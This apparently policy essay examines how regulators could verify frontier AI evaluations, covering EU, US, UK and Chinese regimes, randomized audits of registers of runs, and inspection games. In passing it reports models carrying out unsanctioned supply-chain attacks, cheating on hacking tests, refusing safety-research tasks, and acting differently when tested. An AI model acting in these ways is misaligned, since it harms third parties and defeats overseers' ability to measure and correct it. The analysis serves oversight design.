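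In October 2026, Hungary circulated an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. 444.hu's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that its members could take part while a developer was still building and testing a model. They would assess risks and could intervene if necessary, even slowing or stopping development of a model they considered dangerous. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* adds that Hungary wants evaluators who already have security clearance, and national contact points for cases where a company loses control of a model.

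FAST would mainly change when inspectors get access. Article 92 already lets the Commission appoint its own experts and demand access, but it has to state its reasons and set a deadline each time, and by then the developer has finished many of its tests. A team present during testing would see the developer's runs before anyone decided which to report. It would also need a way to follow work across a large company, since a few inspectors can't watch every experiment.

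The proposal has no legal force. At a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said that Europe had to go beyond studies and ministerial statements. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for independent outside experts in development and testing, but said companies' voluntary promises weren't enough. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, the French and Estonian ministers spoke in general terms about Europe's role in safety and the need for a shared understanding of the risks. The article doesn't mention either of them endorsing the Hungarian team. Calea Europeană reports that Finland and Estonia had separately asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

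### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They must send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This goes further than the EU Code, whose reports are due at release.

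The weak point of SB 53 is the summaries, which developers write themselves about tests they chose. A developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a rule that should cover a developer that summarises ten alarming results as reassuring. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to report how many times they ran a test, and it doesn't give the state power to run its own tests. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest developers.

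*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law's general approach. The law relies on developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives government bodies ways to check the claims. The report says this produces evidence for later laws without locking in rules that might quickly become outdated. It also concedes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". This matters because the state would mostly have to trust developers if few people could check their claims.

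New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so there is no evidence from it yet. Illinois' SB 315 also requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

The developer therefore picks the auditor and presumably pays for the audit, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The Illinois auditor also has a narrower job, which is to check whether the developer has complied with the law. The law requires a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess risks. An auditor could confirm that a company had fully followed its framework even if the framework left every important choice to the company.

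*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes current company policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". An auditor would find it hard to identify a breach of such a promise. A yearly audit can still be useful if a company's framework makes more specific commitments, such as naming a test and the score that would delay a release.

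### Government testing by agreement

At the federal level, a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), chooses and runs tests, but only on models that developers agree to share. CAISI already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Hatheway (2026) points out in the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the agreements are voluntary and that CAISI concentrates on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. CAISI also describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Hatheway concludes that its tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry.

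Because access is voluntary, a developer that can't control which questions CAISI asks can still decide whether to offer a model, which checkpoint to offer and for how long. If it declines, CAISI has no score to report. Companies may still have good reasons to take part. A government can test for risks that depend on classified knowledge, and refusing could damage a company's relations with the government, an important customer.

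The White House has also drawn up a framework for voluntary testing but decided not to publish the update it finished in the summer of 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised this decision after Axios reported it on 4 August. According to the critique, the government won't disclose the test criteria, the evaluators, the companies it has invited or the results. The author accepts that some details could help attackers but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria.

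Officials might see everything under the framework and choose demanding tests, but the public can't tell whether they do, or whether a company passed because of its model or its political connections. This problem is different from a developer hiding results from a regulator. The public might also suspect that a company was punished for political reasons. The Cato Institute cites the export controls that the administration placed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a case of the government judging a model unsafe for release. If the criteria are secret, neither a favoured company nor a punished one can show whether it deserved the result.

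The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. It doesn't give any agency a legal right to see a result that a company wants to withhold, though a company that signs may feel bound by its promises.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models with developers' consent, and no law entitles it to see a model before release. A few days after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, its CEO, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Martino Lena cites the two decisions to argue that companies' good faith is substituting for regulation. Either decision may have been reasonable, but Anthropic alone decided who could examine its models.

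### China's question banks

China tells providers in much more detail how to test, though mainly for forbidden content rather than dangerous abilities. The method comes from TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that the later national standard for generative AI services builds on. A provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It then tests the service on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a second draw of at least 300 questions that it should refuse, the service must refuse at least 95%. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, and it submits a report when it registers the service. Separate rules from 2023 require providers to cooperate with official inspections and explain their training data and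 algorithms.

The fixed numbers prevent some kinds of selection. A provider can't run 20 questions and report a perfect score, or decide on the pass mark afterwards. But it writes the questions, so it can fill the bank with easy ones as long as they cover the listed risks. It also draws the sample of questions used in the test. Suppose a service gives acceptable answers to 89% of a 2,000-question bank, and answers each question the same way every time. It would pass about 9% of the time on a single random draw of 1,000 questions, and about 60% of the time if the provider made ten draws and submitted the best one.

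## Tests chosen by the regulator

The most direct remedy for selection is to take the choice away from the tested party. If officials drew the questions for China's tests, for example, a provider could no longer keep drawing until its service passed. But a test involves many other choices, and the developer usually keeps control of some of them.

### From the risk to the result

The regulator starts by picking a risk and a model. For example, it could order a chemistry test for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose system card lists none. The developer can then no longer leave that risk untested, but it may have other models the regulator doesn't know about. The regulator also has to prioritize. In its first year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models.

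The regulator then writes or buys a held-out test, whose content the developer doesn't see before the model takes it. This stops the developer from picking the easiest format or training the model on the questions. Buying a test is quicker than writing one, but the seller may already have supplied it to the developer. OpenAI runs SecureBio's virology questions itself, so they would no longer work as a held-out test of OpenAI's models.

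The regulator names the checkpoint and settings to be tested, so the developer can't submit a less dangerous version of the model or use a weaker harness. But the regulator can only name a checkpoint it knows about, and it needs a way to confirm that it is testing that one. The developer may also change the model between the test and the release.

Getting access is often the hardest step. The European Commission can demand it under the AI Act, but most government testers have to ask. AISI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have committed to work with the institute as part of their agreements with the UK government. Those commitments evidently have limits. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1 caused concern inside the institute and the government. A developer that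 can refuse access could offer only the models it expects to do well, although nothing suggests that this was Anthropic's reason.

The developer's permission matters much less for open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the hacking abilities of one such model, Kimi K3. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't limit how long outsiders test the model or which settings they use.

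If the regulator runs the test itself, the developer can't repeat it and keep the best result. But if the model stays on the developer's servers, the questions have to be sent there, and the developer may see them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about a tool for searching Meta's advertisements. According to the report, Meta monitored the terms that Japanese regulators used to search for scam adverts, ran the same searches, and deleted what it found before the regulators could see it. A regulator can also watch the developer's staff run a test, which lets it benefit from their skill but shows them every question.

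The regulator scores the answers by a rule it set in advance, which covers how to count refusals and cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so it can't treat cheating as rare. The developer may still control whether the regulator sees the model's reasoning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes seeing that reasoning as a way to tell refusals from real limits on ability.

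Finally, the regulator decides what to tell the developer. A detailed report helps the developer fix a dangerous weakness, but also helps it train the next model for the same test. A simple pass or fail reveals less about the test. But a developer that can adjust and resubmit its model without limit will probably pass eventually, so the regulator also has to limit retakes.

### Government tests in 2026

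In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. TNW put the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI designed the evaluation, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test a pre-release version of Astra with the filters on hacking requests switched off.

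The institute also set the scope of *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four leading models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. The study confirmed no cases of sabotage, but the snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do safety-related research tasks. A refusal provides little evidence about whether the model would have sabotaged the task, so even a tester that chooses its own questions may not be able to answer them.

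A government tester also becomes responsible for what the model does during the test. During one set of cyber evaluations, AISI discovered that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed the 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 10 of them. AISI has since tightened its security and says that work remains. A developer could reasonably cite the incident as a reason to be cautious about handing over a model with its filters off.

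### How much access a tester needs

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* separates access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. It then combines them into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and answers, with the model's reasoning, several checkpoints, and versions without refusal training or filters | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about the developer's own results, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
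| 2 | Adds fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own examples) and the probabilities the model assigns to each word | Adds detailed evaluation methods and the settings of the deployed product | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Adds the model's internal calculations | Adds full internal evaluation reports, transcripts and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The paper suggests the first level for minor updates and low-risk models, the second for significant jumps in ability, and the third for larger jumps or cases where release depends on the result. It matches the levels to three standards in the EU Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This matching is an interpretation, because the Code doesn't define access levels and the 20 days it mentions are only an example.

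Evaluators have often received less than first-level access. The paper reports that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It nevertheless argues that developers could provide the second level, because the security risks are modest and other industries already manage similar ones. No outside evaluator appears to have tried the third level on a closed model.

The most important part of the table for detecting selection is what the tester learns about the developer's own results. At the first level, the tester has only the developer's statement about those results. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal ones. Only at the third level would a tester read the full internal reports and be able to check whether the developer's tests had gone worse.

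### What could go wrong

A regulator knows less about a model than its developer does, and may choose the wrong tests. It can reduce this risk by asking for the developer's own results and concerns before choosing. The developer can then influence the choice through what it discloses, but it can't be sure which disclosures the regulator will investigate.

Regulators may also be worse at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. On a test of dangerous abilities, poor elicitation produces a low score, which looks reassuring. AISI reports that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability, and even how fast the whole field appears to progress. A developer could therefore benefit from a regulator's small budget without hiding anything. The regulator can demand more computing power and the right to fine-tune the model, and it can treat a low score as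 a lower bound on the model's ability. Help from the developer's staff is less reliable, because they have little reason to try hard if a high score would delay their product. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, whoever chose it.

Both sides have secrets to protect. A biology test may contain hazardous material, and the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. Evaluators who work with several developers might also accidentally pass ideas between them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends measures that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. RUSI (2026), a defence and security think tank, used specialist workshops to develop a matrix of access types, their risks and ways to reduce those risks. Secure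 hardware might eventually protect both the test and the model.

A secret standard is harder to make fair. A developer that fails can't show that the questions were flawed, and the public can't tell whether the regulator was too lenient. The regulator could publish the pass mark, a description of what the test measures and the questions it has retired, and let an independent expert with security clearance hear appeals. It could also agree on the questions with the developer in advance and keep secret only which ones it will use.

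### A fixed test or a secret pool

A regulator that uses one fixed test can compare models directly because they all face the same questions. But if the developer sees the questions as they arrive, the test is unseen only the first time it is used. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 30% of the test's attack prompts, and its developer then trains it to refuse exactly those prompts. When the regulator reuses the test, the failure rate would be 0%, though the model would be no safer against other prompts.

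Now suppose the regulator has a secret pool of 1,000 prompts and draws 100 at random for each test. After five tests, the developer has seen about 41% of the pool, and the failure rate on the sixth test would be about 18%. That is still misleading, so the regulator would have to replace prompts after using them. Random draws also make comparisons between models noisier, because some models get easier prompts than others.

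Godinot and colleagues propose an audit in which the developer never learns which questions the auditor used. They designed it for fairness tests of systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor compares the rate of positive answers for two groups and fails the system if the gap is too wide. Developers can easily cheat on such tests if they can see the questions. In an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, a developer whose system exceeds the permitted gap by one percentage point can pass by changing two answers.

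The proposed audit works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases. Either can propose the set, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The provider records its system's answer to every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the answers later.
3. The auditor picks cases at random and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in a database without its owner learning which entry.
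4. The auditor calculates the gap for those cases and decides whether the system passes.

A cheating provider therefore has to change answers across the whole set, and change more than the minimum in case of an unlucky draw. These extra changes make the provider easier to catch with "canaries", cases for which the auditor already knows the system's real answer, perhaps from using the public service.

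In one calculation, a provider wants to hide half of a racial gap in predictions of reoffending. In an ordinary audit, it would need to change 39 of 1,389 answers, and an auditor with 50 canaries would catch it 68% of the time. With the hidden draw, Godinot and colleagues assume it changes 156 of 2,778 answers, and the detection rate rises to 90%. The method does much worse when one group is small. On a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, 50 canaries would catch the provider only 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary audit.

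These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The main theorem gives a number of changes that would be enough for the provider to pass with a chosen probability, but not the smallest such number. A normal approximation suggests that about 95 changes would give the provider in the reoffending example an 80% chance of passing. The canaries would then catch the provider about 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 68% in an ordinary audit.

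The guarantees also assume that the agreed cases represent real use, that the regulator can make the provider take part, and that the provider fails to recognise most canaries. For AI models, the method would suit a long list of short prompts that test refusals, but not a held-out biology test, because the developer sees every question in the set. Testing agents this way would also be expensive, because the developer has to run every task in the set, including those the auditor never checks.

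### A menu with prices

Developers can't choose the tests when the regulator uses a fixed test or a secret pool. A menu gives them some choice, but the regulator sets the payoffs so that a developer with a bad model expects to lose money whichever option it picks.

The idea comes from drug regulation. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) imagine a trial that costs $10 million and gives a useless drug a 5% chance of approval. A company that knows its drug is useless would lose $5 million on average by running the trial if approval is worth $100 million, but would gain $40 million on average if approval is worth $1 billion. At the higher value, the same test gives companies a reason to submit useless drugs. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) credits Tetenov (2016) with showing how to set a test's strictness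 according to these costs and benefits.

Bates and colleagues replace the single pass mark with a menu of licences. The company picks one, pays for the trial, and can then earn up to a limit that depends on the result. The regulator allows only licences that would, on average, pay a company with a bad product no more than the cost of the trial. Such a licence's payout divided by the trial cost is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is bad. Bates and colleagues prove that a menu deters bad products if and only if every licence's payout is an e-value multiplied by the trial cost. They also prove that these menus give the regulator the best worst-case outcome when it doesn't know how many bad products there are.

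Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply this framework to AI providers. Suppose, for example, that the regulator wants to admit only models that block more than 80% of attacks. It charges a fee of €1 million, tries 20 hidden attacks, and offers two licences:

| Licence | Average payout if the model blocks 80% | Average payout if the model blocks 95% |
|---|---|---|
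| Up to €14 million for blocking at least 19 | €0.97 million | €10.3 million |
| Up to €4.8 million for blocking at least 18 | €0.99 million | €4.4 million |

A provider whose model blocks 80% or less loses money on average with either licence. A provider whose model blocks 95% earns more on average with the first licence, but would lose its fee 26% of the time, compared with 8% with the second. A small company might therefore prefer the second. The regulator doesn't need to know which licence suits the provider, because neither attracts providers with bad models.

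This deterrent fails if one fee buys several attempts. If a provider with an 80% model could take the test ten times and submit the best result, it would average about €7.2 million on the first licence. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts that still deter bad products when evidence accumulates and the company can stop whenever it likes. A regulator could, for instance, promise €20 million the first time a running evidence score reaches 20. A provider with a bad model has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching that score, however long it continues, so its average payout is no more than the €1 million fee. This works only if every result counts towards the score, including the bad ones.

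### Which rules a menu can enforce

The main theorem in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* states that, for a given rule, some menu keeps out every non-compliant provider and attracts every compliant one if and only if two conditions hold. The first is that every random mixture of non-compliant models would also count as non-compliant, judged by the results it produces. The second is a technical condition about borderline cases.

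A checklist often breaks this rule. Suppose a model must block more than 80% of dangerous biology requests and more than 80% of hacking requests. Model A blocks 100% of the biology requests and 70% of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to A or B at random would block 85% of each kind and pass, although a user who keeps retrying would soon reach the model that is weaker on that kind of request.

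The mixture's average payout on any licence is the average of the payouts for A and B, so if A and B both lose money, the mixture does too. An honest model that blocks 85% of each kind also loses money, because its results have the same distribution as the mixture's. The regulator therefore has to either make the market profitable for A or B, or shut out an honest provider that complies.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this problem. The regulator could adopt a stricter rule that also excludes the mixtures. In this example, the two percentages would have to add up to more than 180, so a model that blocks 89% of each kind would fail. The regulator could instead require a good weighted average rather than a good score on each item, which would let strength against hacking make up for weakness in biology. Neither option is attractive for catastrophic risks. Glazer and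 Rubinstein's case for doing without random checks depends on a similar condition.

The experiments use simulated data and small image classifiers, not language models. In one, a provider's model identified birds partly by whether the background was land or water, which the regulator had forbidden. That model did not earn back its entry fee of 15 units, while a model that relied less on the background earned the maximum of 250.

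Because a leading AI model could be so profitable, the test would have to be very demanding to deter bad providers. If a test costs $1 million and the model could earn $10 billion, the test deters a provider with a bad model only if that model passes at most 0.01% of the time. To rule out a model that blocks 80% of attacks at that level, the regulator would need to see at least 42 attacks blocked in a row. Bates and colleagues found the same problem with drugs. In their model of a loose approval process with a $50 million trial, a placebo that would earn $10 billion if approved was worth $444 million to its maker on average.

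*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes these contracts as targeting companies that know they have a placebo. An AI developer may sincerely believe that a dangerous model is safe, in which case the prospect of losing the fee won't deter it from paying and taking the test. The test may still catch the problem, but if it doesn't, losing the fee later wouldn't undo a catastrophe.

No AI law in force limits a developer's earnings according to a test score. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues note that a schedule of penalties, which would be closer to the fines regulators already use, could serve the same purpose as licences.

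## Random draws from a register of runs

A test written by the regulator produces new evidence, but it doesn't show how the developer's own tests went. The regulator could ask for all of those results, but a developer may have thousands, some containing hazardous details or trade secrets, and few regulators could read them all. A random draw lets the regulator read a small part of the records and infer something about the rest.

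The draw needs a register of runs, meaning a list of all evaluation runs that the developer fixes before the verifier picks from it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer lists every run, with its test, checkpoint, settings, date, score and transcripts.
2. The developer commits to the list, so that it can't change any entry later.
3. The two sides produce a random number, which determines the entries to open.
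4. The developer opens those entries in full, and the verifier compares them with what the developer has reported.

The verifier is looking for damaging runs, meaning those that contradict what the developer told the regulator. For example, a run might have a hacking score above the warning line that the developer left out of its report.

### Fixing the list

Once the developer has made a commitment to a file, the developer can't alter the file, and the verifier can't read it until the developer reveals it. The usual tool is a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If the developer sends the string on Monday and the file on Friday, the verifier can apply the formula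 to the file and check that the strings match.

The string hides the file only if the verifier can't guess the file's contents. If an entry held only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, the verifier could hash all 101 possibilities and look for a match. The developer therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveals that number when opening the entry.

With a single hash of the whole list, the developer would have to reveal every entry to prove one. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten avoid this with a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, until only one hash is left, which it gives the verifier at the start. For a register of 1,000 runs, the tree has ten levels, so the developer can prove any one entry by showing it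 with ten other hashes, and the verifier learns nothing about the other 999 entries.

The scheme was designed for North Korea, which might refuse to hand over a full list of its nuclear sites because the list could be used to target them. Several of its details would suit an AI register. Each entry includes a random number supplied by the inspectors, which proves that the state wrote the entry after receiving the number. Entries also have layers, so the state can reveal a site's type before revealing its contents. An AI developer could likewise show the test's name, the checkpoint and the date from the start, and keep the score and transcripts sealed.

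Philippe and colleagues also suggest regular commitments, each including a hash of the previous one. A developer that did this every week couldn't change its record of March runs in September after learning of an upcoming inspection. It could still have left a run off the list in March, so the verifier has to check for omissions by other means.

The order of the steps matters because each side could exploit a different order. If the verifier named the entries it would open, say 17, 203 and 688, before the developer had committed to the register, the developer could put harmless runs in those places. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, addresses the same problem in computer chips. It requires chips to save copies of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at random times, because a developer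 that knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before a save.

### A random number neither side controls

Even if the developer and the verifier distrust each other, they can generate the random number together by using commitments a second time. A developer who generated it alone could keep trying until the number selected harmless runs, and if the verifier generated it alone, the developer might suspect the verifier of looking for trade secrets.

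1. The developer secretly chooses 412, and the verifier secretly chooses 873. Each adds a long random string to its number and sends the other side the hash.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, the two sides reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks the other's hash.
3. They add the numbers to get 1,285 and drop the thousands, which leaves 285. The developer opens entry 285.

The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. If the verifier's number is evenly random, every total from 0 to 999 is equally likely once the two sides drop the thousands, whichever number the developer picks. Each side therefore has to trust only its own choice. Without the hashes, whoever spoke second could control the outcome. A developer that heard 873 and wanted to open entry 500 could answer 627, because the two numbers add up to 1,500.

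To draw 50 entries, the two sides could do this once with a much longer number and feed it into a public program that picks all 50. Either side could rerun the program to check the draw.

The party that reveals its number second can still block a result it dislikes, because it learns the result first and can then refuse to reveal its number or claim that its computer failed. The rules therefore have to count a developer's refusal as a failed inspection, not as a reason to start again.

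The two sides could also use a random number from a public source, provided the source publishes it after the developer has committed to its register. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, proposes this for a state that limits its missiles without a treaty partner. The state would make a cryptographically protected declaration, let a public random number generator select silos, and show by satellite that they were empty. An AI developer could use the same method to open part of its register before any law required it.

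### How many runs to draw

Suppose the register has *N* runs, *d* of them damaging, and the verifier draws *n* different runs. The chance that it sees at least one damaging run is

1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from *N*. The top of the fraction counts the draws that avoid every damaging run, and the bottom counts all possible draws, so the fraction is the chance of missing them all.

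With 1,000 runs, the results are as follows:

| Damaging runs | Chance that 50 draws find at least one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 5 | 23% | 450 |
| 20 | 64.5% | 138 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 |

If the developer picked the runs, these chances could all be zero. If 20 runs in the register were damaging, the developer could show the regulator only the other 980. A regulator that read those 980, or 98% of the register, would learn less about what the developer was hiding than one that read 50 runs drawn at random.

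The number of draws the verifier needs depends mostly on the share of damaging runs and hardly at all on the length of the register. If a register of 10,000 runs contains 200 damaging ones, again 2%, 50 draws will include at least one of them about 64% of the time.

If the verifier opens 50 of 1,000 runs at random and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 57 of the 1,000 are damaging. Random draws are therefore good at exposing a developer that routinely leaves out bad results, but they are likely to miss a single run in which a model did something alarming.

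The developer can lower the chance of a damaging run being drawn by choosing what to list as a run. If it lists its 20 damaging runs as a single "exploratory batch", the chance that 50 draws include the batch is about 5%, compared with 64.5% for at least one damaging run when they are listed separately. If it lists them separately but adds 9,000 trivial runs to the original 1,000, the chance falls to under 10%. The regulator has to define a run before the developer starts listing them, and it can't allow a second draw. If the developer could repeat the original draw once, its chance of escaping detection would rise from about 35% to 58%.

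The formula also holds only if the verifier recognises a damaging run on opening it. A high score is easy to spot, but the problem may be in the transcripts, for example if the model cheated in a tenth of its attempts. As with the EU Code's five samples, reading five random transcripts from each run would reveal the cheating only 41% of the time. With 20 such runs in the register, 50 draws would expose at least one about 34% of the time, roughly half the formula's figure.

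A verifier can also wrongly accuse an honest developer. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a monograph that grew out of work on nuclear safeguards, distinguishes such false alarms from missed violations. Suppose an honest developer misconfigured 1% of its 1,000 runs, and those ten look alarming. Fifty random draws would include at least one of them about 40% of the time, so a regulator that fined developers for every alarming run would often punish honest ones. The developer needs a chance to explain, and its explanation is much more convincing if it marked the run as broken in the register before the draw.

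### Finding the decisive run

The verifier can improve its odds by grouping runs by type and drawing more from the groups where a hidden result would matter most. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 entries are biology and hacking tests on versions of the model without refusal training, and the verifier takes 40 of its 50 draws from that group. If the group contains one decisive run, the chance of finding it rises from 5% to 40%. If it contains five, the chance of finding at least one rises from 23% to 93%.

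This reduces coverage elsewhere. If the five damaging runs are among the other 900 entries, the remaining ten draws have only about a 5% chance of including one, compared with 23% for a plain draw.

Weighting does the same thing more gradually, by giving riskier entries a higher chance of selection. The weights could reflect the danger being tested, the ability of the checkpoint or the computing power used. Weighting by computing power would also make padding the register less effective, because thousands of tiny runs would add little to the total weight.

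Both methods depend on labels that the developer writes. A developer with one bad result on a hacking test could file it under general coding, where the verifier rarely looks. So the verifier should keep drawing some entries from the low-risk groups, partly to check their labels. The regulator should treat a false label as a violation in itself.

The verifier can also pick a few runs for cause, meaning for a specific reason. It might pick a run of a test that is missing from the developer's report, a run that stopped early, or the last run before the developer changed the scoring rule. An employee might also tell it where to look. If the visible part of each register entry gives the test, checkpoint and date, the verifier can spot such cases without opening the rest of the entry.

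To find a single decisive run, three or four well-chosen picks may work better than 50 random ones, but nobody can calculate how much better. The verifier also has to report the two kinds of pick separately. Only the random ones can support an estimate of how many runs in the whole register are damaging, because the others come from places that already looked suspicious.

### When hiding results stops paying

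The risk of discovery can persuade a developer not to hide any runs, even if a draw wouldn't find every hidden run. Suppose the developer gains *G* from concealment if the verifier misses it and loses *F* if the verifier finds it. If the chance of detection is *p*, the developer's expected gain from concealment is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*, which is negative when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *F*).

If the penalty equals the gain, the chance of detection has to exceed 50% to deter a developer from hiding 20 runs in 1,000, and 50 draws are enough. If the penalty is four times the gain, the threshold is 20%, and 11 draws are enough.

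The same calculation can be applied to current penalties. Suppose hiding 20 runs lets a developer release a model that earns it an extra $1 billion. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined at most 3% of that turnover, or $600 million. This puts the threshold at 62.5%, which 50 draws are just enough to exceed. Under California's SB 53, a single maximum penalty of $1 million would raise the threshold to 99.9%, and the verifier would need to draw 290 runs.

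These figures assume that discovery always leads to a fine. The US government hasn't collected the billions of dollars in fines it could have imposed for unreported drug trials. If the EU fined only one in ten of the developers it caught, the expected fine would be $60 million and the verifier would need 133 draws. Customers and investors might also punish a developer for hiding results, which would reduce the number of draws needed.

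Random draws are the weakest deterrent when a developer hides a single decisive run. Fifty plain draws find that run 5% of the time, so the penalty would have to be more than 19 times the gain from hiding it. A developer that understands the odds would hide one very bad result and report the other 19.

*Timely inspection and deterrence*, which studies inspections under formal agreements, also defines deterrence as making the expected gain from a violation smaller than the gain from behaving legally. It adds a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. For a dangerous model, that time may run out at release, or earlier if the developer's own staff are already using it. An annual draw could therefore come too late, even if it led to a large fine.

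### Inspection games

Game theorists call a problem like this an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources checks whether someone who would gain by breaking a rule is obeying it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which began with arms control in the 1960s. Inspection games differ from ordinary quality control, where a factory samples its products for accidental faults, because the person being inspected may try to avoid detection.

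In a typical inspection game, each side can exploit any fixed plan the other adopts. If the inspector always checks the same places, the inspected party cheats elsewhere, and the inspector likewise goes wherever that party always cheats. Both sides therefore choose at random, with carefully calculated probabilities.

Avenhaus and colleagues also stress "leadership", meaning that the inspector announces its strategy and commits to it. A regulator can publish its selection probabilities while keeping secret which entries it will draw, and a developer that knows the risk has a reason to comply. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on the idea, points out that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases, so a strategy that assumes cheating may be the wrong one, and the inspector needs the strategy that best deters violations.

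*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods. Suppose a regulator can inspect a developer's register once in four quarters, and that the developer would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain by concealing something successfully. By von Stengel's formula, the regulator should inspect in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If it hasn't yet inspected, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. If the regulator commits to this schedule, the developer obeys the rules until the inspection has taken place.

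Once the developer sees that the inspection has happened, it can safely hide results until the year ends, and there is a 60% chance that the regulator inspects before the last quarter. A regulator could avoid this by deciding at random each quarter whether to inspect, even if it had already inspected that year. If the gain from hiding results equaled the penalty for being caught, the chance of inspection each quarter would have to be above 50%, even if each inspection caught every violation. The regulator would therefore average more than two inspections a year instead of one.

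Von Stengel shows that the best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the other side plans, how much it would earn from each, or whether an earlier violation has gone unnoticed. This is encouraging for regulators, who would rarely know any of these things about an AI developer.

### What a recent paper on audits adds

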